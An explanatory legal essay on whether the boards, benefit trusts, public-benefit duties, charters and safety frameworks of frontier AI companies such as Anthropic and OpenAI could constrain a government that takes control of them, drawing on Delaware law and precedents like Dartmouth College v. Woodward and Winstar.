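# What happens to the boards, charters and benefit trusts of frontier AI companies if a government takes control

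## How frontier AI companies are governed and how a government could take control

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most are ordinary for-profit corporations or divisions of them. Two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a mission structure, which is a legal arrangement meant to hold a company to a purpose other than profit. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's operating company, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The people who designed these arrangements worried mainly about what investors would want from such a company. It is much less clear what the arrangements would do against a government. In a state takeover, a government gains the power to decide how a company develops or uses its AI. It can do this without buying the company, and some forms of takeover leave every director in place.

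### Boards, duties and votes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the relations among their shareholders, directors and executives. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the senior executives, who make the daily decisions. At an AI company, those can include whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated alternative, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's arrangements that explicitly requires executives to defer to the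 board on such a question.

*The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, sets out two duties that directors owe. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and to keep their own interests out of it. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. The rule does not let directors cause the company to break the law in order to make a profit. A board can therefore fight a government order in court, but it cannot treat defying a valid one as an ordinary business decision.

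Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to users, employees or the wider public. Under the established model, described in a Delaware Courts opinion in a suit against Meta's directors, directors owe the duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. The shareholder who sued had argued that directors should serve stockholders as diversified investors, because prudent investors hold many companies at once. Open Casebook's *The Basics*, a law-school text, explains that shareholders elect and remove directors, and that American courts readily grant shareholders standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to enforce directors' duties.

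So it matters who holds the votes, and a shareholder's voting power need not match their financial stake. The Delaware Code gives each share one vote by default, but a company can change this in its certificate of incorporation, the filed document that creates the corporation and fixes its share classes. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows classes with full, limited or no voting power. A certificate can also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Control shares are shares that carry decisive votes but little or no claim on the company's money.

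Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, with one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same rights except that it generally carries no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which votes on a few matters and pays nothing. The trust holds Class T, which also pays nothing and elects a majority of the board. The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on money but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Its votes increase in proportion to the number of Class A shares, so if Class A holders have 499 million votes, the founders' share has 501 million. Someone who bought every Class A share would still lose any ordinary vote that the founders opposed. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows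 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this design with well-known precedents for founder control and with the New York Times's structure.

Lawyers also call the certificate of incorporation a charter, which can be confused with the OpenAI Charter. That document, published in 2018, is a public statement of principles and does not create shares or assign votes. Its best-known passage commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 that omit this commitment, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

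### Who has a mission structure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC is a for-profit company, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's named public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

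A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation uses special voting rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. Its stake at the October 2025 restructuring was 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust chooses four of the seven directors through its Class T shares, and the founders' votes control the election of the other three. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

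Law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form does very little to keep a company from putting profit first. The form relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and a profit-driven company can satisfy all three while using the public benefit as a pretext. They put more weight on who appoints the decision-makers. They wrote before OpenAI restructured, but the argument still applies because the OpenAI Foundation kept its appointment power when the business became a PBC. They also warned that governments might become the most dangerous actors if they entered an AI arms race. However, the protection they describe was designed to shield directors from shareholders who want returns, not from a government.

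Other leading developers have no comparable structure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. Elon Musk's xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024. It kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year.

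### Four routes to state control

A compulsion order is a legally backed government command to do, supply or stop something. It leaves the company's owners and board in place. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a mild example. It used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. A reporting requirement gives the government little control over a company, but an order to supply or withdraw a model would give it much more.

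In a contract takeover, the government gains control through the terms of contracts, security clearances or funding. The company formally agrees to these terms, but may find them hard to refuse if it depends on government work or on government permission to do that work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about such terms, specifically the company's bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

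A government can also buy shares, receive them as a gift or take them by force. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The control a stake brings depends on its votes, so a large holding of ordinary shares may bring little control over a company that also has control shares. A golden share, by contrast, can bring real control with almost no ownership, because it is a government-held share or contract right with vetoes over specified company decisions. Forcing owners to give up their shares is a taking, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation.

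The most direct way for a government to take control of a company is to take over its management, which it can do without changing who owns the shares. In September 2008 a federal regulator did this to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back much of the American mortgage market. It used conservatorship, a legal status in which a government agency runs a company in place of its board and shareholders.

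A government can combine these routes. For example, threatening a company with a compulsion order is an effective way to win a dispute over contract terms.

### Soft nationalization

Government control of a frontier AI company can range from individual controls to formal state ownership, which is what people tend to picture when they discuss nationalization. Soft nationalization is a more gradual process in which a government adds controls one at a time and may never need to take ownership.

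The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, describes how the US government could take control in stages. It would first gather information by requiring reports, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. Later it would attach conditions, such as access to training runs, limits on who may use a model, and a say over systems with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The next stage would be operational integration, in which companies do classified development work and depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these steps failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

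There are practical reasons to expect this order. AI developers are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products, and a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Gradual control avoids most of these questions. The essay compares it to the defense industry, where firms stay in private hands but work under security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis. Beijing could seize a company more easily than Washington could, but it has less need to, because it can already steer firms through registration rules, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A seizure might also drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable.

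This forecast is plausible but far from certain. The early steps have happened. Developers cooperate with government testers, and an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release. Several AI executives reportedly think officials expect this access whether or not a rule requires it. The later steps depend on events, and The Cairo Review names four that could speed them up: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Any of these could lead a government to skip steps.

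The label is also too broad, because it includes companies that still make their own decisions, such as one that submits a model for testing but could have declined. State takeover begins when a company can no longer realistically refuse, and when the pressure is informal, it can be hard for even the company's directors to tell when that happens. Still, if the gradual account is roughly right, mission structures will face compulsion orders and contract terms well before anyone tries to take a share or remove a director. Compulsion orders and contract terms are the two routes that leave the legal form of the board, the trust and the Foundation intact.

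### Why the question became practical

Until 2026, government control of frontier AI companies was mostly a subject for scenario writers. That year, during the dispute over military use, the government threatened Anthropic with an order under the DPA. In June an export-control directive led to restrictions on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which the company had judged ready for release. The same month President Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies, for which The Cairo Review names the Intel stake as a possible precedent. Three of the four routes to government control had therefore come up within about half a year, two of them against Anthropic, which has a mission structure. In November Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, which made the question of who might buy them more immediate.

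The useful question for each route to government control is who still owes what to whom afterwards, and who can enforce it. Asking only whether a mission structure "survives" can hide changes in who holds power. For example, a trust can keep its right to elect directors after the government has taken over the decisions those directors used to make, or a director can owe the same duty as before to a new majority shareholder, the state.

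## Whether a private commitment can bind a government

A commitment binds someone in law when ignoring it would breach a duty and somebody else can act on the breach. Five questions help in judging any arrangement that a company describes as binding:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. To whom do they owe it?
3. Who has standing to bring a claim over a breach?
4. What could a court order?
5. What higher law could displace the duty?

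A commitment in a company's certificate of incorporation binds its directors, but only until a higher law overrides it. Suppose an AI company's certificate forbade it to build weapons. The directors would owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty to comply. If they began a weapons project anyway, a stockholder could sue, and a court could order them to stop. But a valid federal order to build the weapon would displace that duty.

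The company's directors and officers are the easiest to bind, because they hold office under its certificate of incorporation and state law. A later owner is harder to bind. Shares carry whatever votes and limits the certificate attaches to them, so a rule in the certificate survives a sale, but only until the new owner has enough votes to change it. A promise the seller made personally does not bind the buyer unless the buyer also agrees to it. A government that buys shares is in the same position as any other buyer, except that it can also make law.

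A company's certificate of incorporation does not bind the state when it acts as a state, because the state holds no office under the certificate and never agreed to it. Any duty the state owes has to come from a constitution, a statute or a contract that the state itself signed.

### The argument that nothing binds Washington

There is a short argument that no mission structure can bind the US government:

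1. Mission structures rest on state corporate or trust law and on private contracts.
2. Valid federal law overrides any state law or private contract that conflicts with it.
3. Nobody can sue the federal government unless it has consented to the suit.
4. Therefore no mission structure binds the federal government.

The argument is mostly right, but each premise has a gap, and anyone defending a mission structure in court would have to rely on one of those gaps.

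The first premise is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both depend on Delaware corporate law and Anthropic's trust also depends on trust law. But a higher law sometimes protects a private arrangement against a government. The best-known American example is Dartmouth College v. Woodward, a dispute over control of the college's board.

### How New Hampshire lost Dartmouth College

In 1769 King George III granted a charter for a college in New Hampshire. The charter, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, put the college under twelve trustees who filled their own vacancies. O'Kelley (2021), in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About*, describes what followed. In 1815 the trustees removed the college's president, John Wheelock, the founder's son. His efforts to get the job back drew in the state legislature, which rewrote the charter in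 June 1816.

The new act renamed the college Dartmouth University and enlarged the board from twelve to twenty-one, with the governor naming the nine new trustees. A separate board of twenty-five overseers could veto important decisions, including the choice of president and professors. The act removed no trustees, but the nine new members would need only two of the old ones to form a majority.

Most of the old trustees refused to take part. When the governor arrived for the new board's first meeting, the usual meeting room was locked and the board was two members short of a quorum. In December the legislature responded by lowering the quorum and imposing heavy civil penalties on anyone who acted as a trustee, officer or professor under the old charter. The new board had its quorum in February 1817. It began removing the old trustees, replaced the president and took over the buildings. Nearly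 all the students stayed with the old college, which taught them in lodgings around the town.

The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college secretary, who had joined the new board and kept the college's seal, records and account books. Both sides understood that whoever had a right to those items had a right to run the college. New Hampshire's highest court ruled unanimously for Woodward. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 1819.

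The trustees won under the Contract Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Chief Justice Marshall treated the charter as a contract among the donors, the trustees and the Crown, whose obligations New Hampshire had inherited, and noted that donors had given property in reliance on it. He accepted the state's argument that its changes might be good for the college, but replied that the founders had also contracted for a system of government that would keep the college in the hands of people they approved. On that reasoning, a state breaks the contract if it changes who governs the institution, even if it leaves the stated mission alone. This is probably the closest American law has come to treating the governance structure behind a mission as worth protecting in its own right.

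Marshall also had to answer an objection about who could complain, since the trustees had no money at stake, the donors had given their property away, and no particular student had a right to the college's continued existence. He concluded that the trustees represented everyone else and that only they could assert the charter. His reasoning could help a body like Anthropic's trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. However, Marshall was writing about charities, and federal courts now apply stricter rules on standing.

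### Why the precedent gives little protection today

States got around the decision almost at once by reserving a right to amend charters when they granted them. Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, had conceded in his own opinion that legislatures could do this, a concession O'Kelley calls unnecessary. New Hampshire itself now has such a law, the General Court's *Reserved Power; Limitation*, which lets the legislature alter or repeal any corporation's charter at any time.

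Delaware's version matters more for AI companies. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 394*, the legislature may amend or repeal the corporation law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly", and that law forms part of every certificate of incorporation. A company that incorporates in Delaware has therefore in effect agreed to later changes. The section preserves remedies for liabilities that a corporation or its officers have already incurred, but it does not protect the current rules on directors or share classes from change.

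When a state has reserved the power to alter company charters, courts have let its legislature change who controls a board. In *Miller v. State* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New York company in which private stockholders had elected nine directors and a city four. A later statute changed the split. The stockholders elected their old nine anyway and argued that the original numbers were a contract. They lost because New York had reserved the power to alter charters. Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, an annotated text, notes that judges have sometimes remarked that a state must use the power reasonably and in good faith. But those remarks were made in passing, and relying on them would be risky.

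Delaware's courts still give the legislature wide latitude to change corporate law. In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, decided in February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld 2025 amendments that changed the standards for deals involving controlling stockholders, and allowed them to apply retroactively (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*). The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that Delaware could also change the general rules on which a mission structure depends.

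A simpler reason Dartmouth's victory does not help against the federal government is that the Contract Clause begins with the words "No state shall". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Contract Clause* (2006) explains that the framers wanted to stop state legislatures from rescuing debtors at their creditors' expense. They did not intend to restrict Congress in the same way, and the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over bankruptcy, which allows it to cancel debts. The Supreme Court has confirmed that the clause does not apply to acts of the federal government.

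If Congress passed a law like New Hampshire's for an AI company, the company would need a different argument from Dartmouth's. It could claim that the law took its property and seek just compensation, or claim that the law denied it due process. But the due process test for federal economic laws that disturb private contracts is less demanding than the Contract Clause test for states that break their own contracts. The company would therefore be in a much weaker position against Congress than Dartmouth was against New Hampshire.

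### What federal law displaces

The argument's second premise comes from Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, and federal laws that conform to it, the supreme law of the land. Judges in every state must follow them even when state law conflicts with them. If a valid federal statute requires a company to do something that its certificate of incorporation forbids, the company must follow the statute.

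In practice, the conflict between a company's mission and a government order is often milder than it seems, because directors' duties don't require them to break the law for a mission. Directors who comply with a valid order do not breach their duty to the company by doing so.

When a new law makes a contractual promise impossible to keep, courts usually excuse the party who made it, unless that party took on the risk of such a change. A party that took on the risk owes damages but does not have to break the law to perform. An AI company could therefore promise a partner, or even its own trust, a large sum if a government order forced it to abandon a safety commitment. That promise might be enforceable, but it would be a poor way to restrain a government because the company would be the one paying.

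Federal law overrides a private duty only where the two conflict. An order to supply a particular model would override a duty to withhold it, but a trust would keep its right to elect directors, and the directors would keep their duties in the rest of the business.

### When the federal government has to keep its own promises

The third premise is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to many suits. The Tucker Act allows claims for money when the government breaks a contract or takes property. The Administrative Procedure Act allows people to challenge unlawful action by federal agencies and ask a court to stop it. Neither law allows a claim simply because the government ignored a company's certificate of incorporation. The person suing needs a right that the government itself must respect, such as a right under a contract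 with the government.

The leading case on what that right is worth is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, failed. According to the Court's opinion, regulators estimated in 1985 that closing all the insolvent thrifts would cost $15.8 billion, while the federal insurance fund held $4.55 billion. So they persuaded healthier firms and outside investors to take over failing thrifts, along with their large debts. In return, the regulators agreed to let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill", essentially the gap between what they paid and what the thrift's assets were worth, toward the capital they were required to hold.

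In 1989 Congress barred the practice. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts in the case, and the third survived by raising private money. All three sued for breach of contract, and seven of the nine justices agreed that the government was liable. They disagreed about why, which matters to anyone who wants to write a contract that will bind a government.

The government relied first on the unmistakability rule, under which courts read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter, writing for four justices on this point, found that the rule did not apply because the thrifts wanted the government to bear the cost of changing the rules, as it had agreed to do, and had not asked the court to block the new law or exempt them from it. He compared the promise to Oliver Wendell Holmes's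 example of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but can agree to pay if it stays dry. Justice Scalia, joined by two others, rejected this distinction, reasoning that almost every promise about the future amounts to a promise to pay if it fails. He would have applied the rule and found the government's promise clear enough to satisfy it.

A cautious drafter would try to satisfy both opinions by stating exactly what the government promises and who pays if the law changes. Vague or unfavorable wording can be expensive. In a similar dispute that Souter mentions, a thrift lost because its contract let the government change the capital rules without owing the thrift anything.

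The government's second defense was the sovereign acts doctrine, which excuses it when a "public and general" act interferes with one of its contracts. In an older case, a man named Horowitz bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. A government embargo on rail shipments of silk delayed the delivery, and the price fell before the silk arrived. Horowitz lost his suit because the government had imposed the embargo as a sovereign, for general reasons, and a private seller would also have had an excuse.

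Souter thought the 1989 law was different because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. A fourth, Justice O'Connor, agreed with him on the narrower ground that, even if the law counted as public and general, the contracts had already put the risk of a rule change on the government.

Suppose a federal agency signs a contract limiting how it may use an AI model, and Congress later forbids such limits. On Souter's view, the government would struggle to call this law a general act if it mainly affected the government's own AI contracts. The company might well win damages in a case like *Winstar*. That would make it more expensive for the government to change its mind, but the limits would still be gone.

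A state cannot give up certain powers by contract, however clear the contract is. In 1880 the Supreme Court ruled against a company that had bargained with Mississippi for a charter to run lotteries, which the state outlawed a year later. The Court held that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. A state also cannot contract away its power to take property for public use. These cases concerned states, and the justices in *Winstar* saw no need to decide whether the same limit applies to the federal government. Still, a federal promise never to regulate or take over an AI company would be a very weak foundation for a mission structure.

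Remedies against state and federal governments also differ, to the disadvantage of AI companies. The Dartmouth trustees regained control and recovered the college's property because the Court struck down the state's acts. The Heritage Foundation notes that the Contract Clause does not authorize claims for money damages. A contract claim against the federal government usually brings money and leaves the government's decision in place.

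Damages are a poor substitute for what a mission structure protects. They compensate a company for financial loss, so they mainly benefit its shareholders. If a government breaks a promise not to use a model for surveillance, the company may have lost no money, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract. The company could try to set the amount of damages in advance, but an agency would have little reason to accept a large sum.

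### Lawful and unlawful orders

All of this assumes the government acts lawfully. An order is unlawful if no statute or constitutional power authorizes it, if it violates a constitutional right, or if officials skipped a required procedure. The president's signature does not make such an order lawful. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

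A private duty can neither defeat a lawful order nor make an order unlawful. A court deciding whether the president may compel a company to hand over a model would look at the statute behind the order, and the company's mission would be largely irrelevant. But private duties can matter a good deal to whether anyone brings the case.

Private commitments can give a board a reason to sue. A company that depends on government goodwill may find it easier to comply with a legally doubtful order than to fight it, but directors of a public benefit corporation can point to the stated benefit when shareholders ask why they are spending money on a lawsuit against an important customer. The stated benefit does not oblige them to sue, however. Under the business judgment rule, they could probably decide in good faith that complying was wiser.

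Private rights can also help with standing to sue. Federal courts generally require a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court can remedy. A company that receives an order will normally meet this test. A trust or foundation has a good argument that it does too if the order takes away one of its own rights, such as the right to appoint directors. If the order leaves its rights intact and only dictates what happens to a model, the injury appears to be the company's. Members of the public who think the order is dangerous would usually lack standing.

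O'Kelley's history of the Dartmouth dispute illustrates the risks of relying on a few people to bring the challenge. The case took more than two and a half years from the first act to the final judgment, and the state's board held the buildings for nearly two of those years. A frontier AI model would probably be out of date by then. One medical professor who supported the old college withdrew because he would not risk the fines. The old trustees might also have given in during the summer of 1816 if they had trusted the governor to keep the president and professors in their posts. On Marshall's account of who could assert the charter, nobody else could then have brought the case.

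## Public-benefit duties and published charters: who can enforce them

In the Dartmouth case, the college's trustees could sue on behalf of everyone who had an interest in the college. By contrast, Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs), sections 361 to 368 of its corporation law, requires directors to consider people outside the company but gives those people no right to sue.

### The balancing duty

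Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, the public benefit that a PBC names can be a positive effect on people or communities, or just a reduction in harm. Section 365 doesn't say how much weight directors must give that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects, so a board can claim to have struck a balance whether it puts safety first or gives it very little weight.

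Courts have little room to overrule the board. Directors meet their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. For example, if Anthropic's board read and debated a risk assessment before licensing a model to an intelligence agency, a stockholder who sued because they thought the board had underrated the danger would lose, even if the judge shared that view.

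The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

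### Who can sue

Anthropic's stated public benefit is for humanity, but under section 365 directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone a government surveils using an Anthropic model would have no claim under the statute, and neither would an AI safety group. A state attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's purpose, but the PBC statute gives no official a similar role.

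That leaves the stockholders, and section 367 limits which of them can sue. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they are less than 2%. An older version of the section, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. The current text covers every type of action to enforce the balancing duty, so stockholders cannot avoid the threshold by claiming that they were harmed personally.

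Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). At that price the threshold works out as follows:

- $2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, so a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares.
- Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion.

Listing therefore cut the value of stock needed to sue to about one fifteen-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Many investment funds can afford $2 million of stock, and smaller holders can pool their shares. The number of shares needed depends on the market price on the day the plaintiffs file. At $50 a share, they would need 40,000.

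An unlisted PBC is much harder to sue. The Future of Life Institute puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at the October 2025 restructuring, so the 2% of OpenAI Group needed to sue would have been worth about $10 billion. While OpenAI Group remains unlisted, only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors are likely to qualify on their own.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably cannot sue on its own to enforce the balancing duty, even though it was set up to help keep the company to its mission. Its single share is far below the 2% threshold. Ortutay explains that the trustees cannot sell the share, so it presumably has no market value either. The trust could join a suit with stockholders who own enough shares.

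A state takeover could also change who can sue. If a government bought most of Anthropic's stock and took the company off the exchange, the remaining stockholders could no longer qualify by holding $2 million in stock and would need 2%. If the government bought all the stock, only it could sue.

### What a stockholder could win after a government order

Suppose the government orders Anthropic to supply a model without a safeguard that the company considers essential. The directors comply, and a stockholder with 24,097 shares sues. If the government's order is valid, the suit will almost certainly fail, because a Delaware court could not order the company to do what federal law forbids. Some federal statutes also give companies immunity for obeying orders.

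The stockholder has a better case if the order was legally doubtful, or if the directors gave the government more than it required. The directors might lose the protection of section 365 if the board never asked a lawyer whether it had to comply, or if a director hoping for a government job pushed the decision through, because the section covers only informed and disinterested decisions. A court could then block whatever part of the arrangement no valid law required, but it would be much less likely to tell the board what the right balance was.

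A suit over the balancing duty is unlikely to win damages. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. In a company with the exemption, directors without a conflict would therefore owe no damages for striking a bad balance, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Damages in a derivative suit also go to the company, which may have no loss to recover if the government paid for the model.

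The most valuable remedy a stockholder could win is an injunction before the model is transferred. But the stockholder would have to find out in time, which could be impossible if the order is secret.

### How a company stops being a PBC

Delaware used to make the status harder to take on and to give up. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock before an ordinary company could become a PBC, and a similar rule applied to leaving. The current statute contains neither rule, so Delaware's general rules apply. There are three main ways out:

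- **Amendment.** The board proposes deleting the public benefit from the certificate, and holders of a majority of the votes approve.
- **Merger.** The PBC merges into an ordinary company, whose certificate then governs the combined business.
- **Conversion.** The PBC turns itself into another kind of entity or moves to another state's law.

By default, each of these needs the board's approval and a majority vote, although a company's certificate can require more. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would carry an ordinary stockholder vote, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, directors whom the Foundation appoints would have to propose the change. Section 363 also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, which appears to rule out a merger between the Foundation and the company it controls.

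A government that controlled both the board and a majority of the votes could use any of these methods, but it might not need to. A new board could keep the stated benefit and decide that military work served humanity in the long term, and section 365 would make it hard for a court to reject that decision.

xAI gave up its benefit status so quietly that the change took more than a year to become public. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, dates the company's formation to March 9, 2023. It began as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation in April, with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to get an outside assessment of its compliance each year and publish a report on its public impact.

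In May 2024, about thirteen months later, xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit-corporation status, but this became public only in August 2025. xAI still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation when it went to court against OpenAI in November 2024, and did so again in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That same month, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI with Anthropic among the AI companies that had chosen the form.

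Nobody outside xAI had a legal right that depended on its public-benefit status, which may be why nobody checked it. A listed company could not drop that status so quietly, because it has to tell its stockholders what they are voting on. But a private company with a dominant owner, such as a government, can drop it with a filing that few people will read.

### The OpenAI Charter

The OpenAI Charter is an even weaker legal commitment. It says OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, but the directors of OpenAI Group owe humanity no such duty under the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute. The nonprofit's directors have separate duties under charity law.

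The pledge to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it was more specific, but it was probably not a contract. A rival such as Anthropic therefore probably could not have sued for OpenAI's help, even if it had met all the Charter's conditions. A contract needs identifiable parties, reasonably definite terms and, usually, something given in return. The Charter named no rival and left the details to agreements that OpenAI would make case by case. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and cared enough about safety.

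In April 2026, OpenAI dropped its pledge to assist a careful AI effort, and it did not need any outsider's consent to do so. The loss matters less for resisting a government than it might seem, because a government could have described a national AI project as the kind of effort the pledge covered and argued that OpenAI should hand over its work.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued it for abandoning its founding purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The verdict is discouraging for other donors who relied on OpenAI's mission, even though they might seem to have a stronger claim than the public. It does not settle how much legal force the Charter had, because Musk's claims went well beyond the Charter.

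### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them without asking users or stockholders.

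AI companies have repeatedly revised their published safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice that year, and in September it added the risk of models that manipulate people. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. The OpenAI and Anthropic changes made it easier for them to keep pace with rivals. Either company could make a similar exception for government demands.

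A promise in a framework becomes a contract only if the company also makes it to someone in an agreement. For example, a hospital could buy access to a model on the condition that the developer keeps a particular safeguard. If the developer removed the safeguard, the hospital could sue, but the general public would have no claim. A valid federal order might excuse the developer for removing it.

Deception law covers more of what companies publish, because it does not require a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But the statement has to be specific enough to be false. A claim that a company tests every model for biological-weapons risks before release could meet that standard, though a general aspiration usually would not. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but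 Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

A company can change a policy openly without being deceptive, but it is at risk if it stops following a policy while still claiming to follow it. A secret government order could put a company in that position by requiring it to remove a safeguard and forbidding it to say so. The company might then have to word its public statements very carefully, or withdraw the policy without explaining why.

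California has made the frameworks partly binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They can still change the framework, but must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. The act makes it riskier for a company to secretly ignore its framework but does little to stop the company from openly weakening it.

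Neither kind of enforcement would be much use against the federal government. A valid federal order would override California's requirement wherever the two conflicted. The Federal Trade Commission is part of the federal government, and it seems very unlikely to punish a company for breaking a safety promise when the president had asked the company to break it.

### What an unenforceable duty can still do

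Defenders of the PBC form can accept most of this and still think the form matters. They see the duty as useful mainly to directors who already want to refuse something, because it protects them from their own stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public interest against the price.

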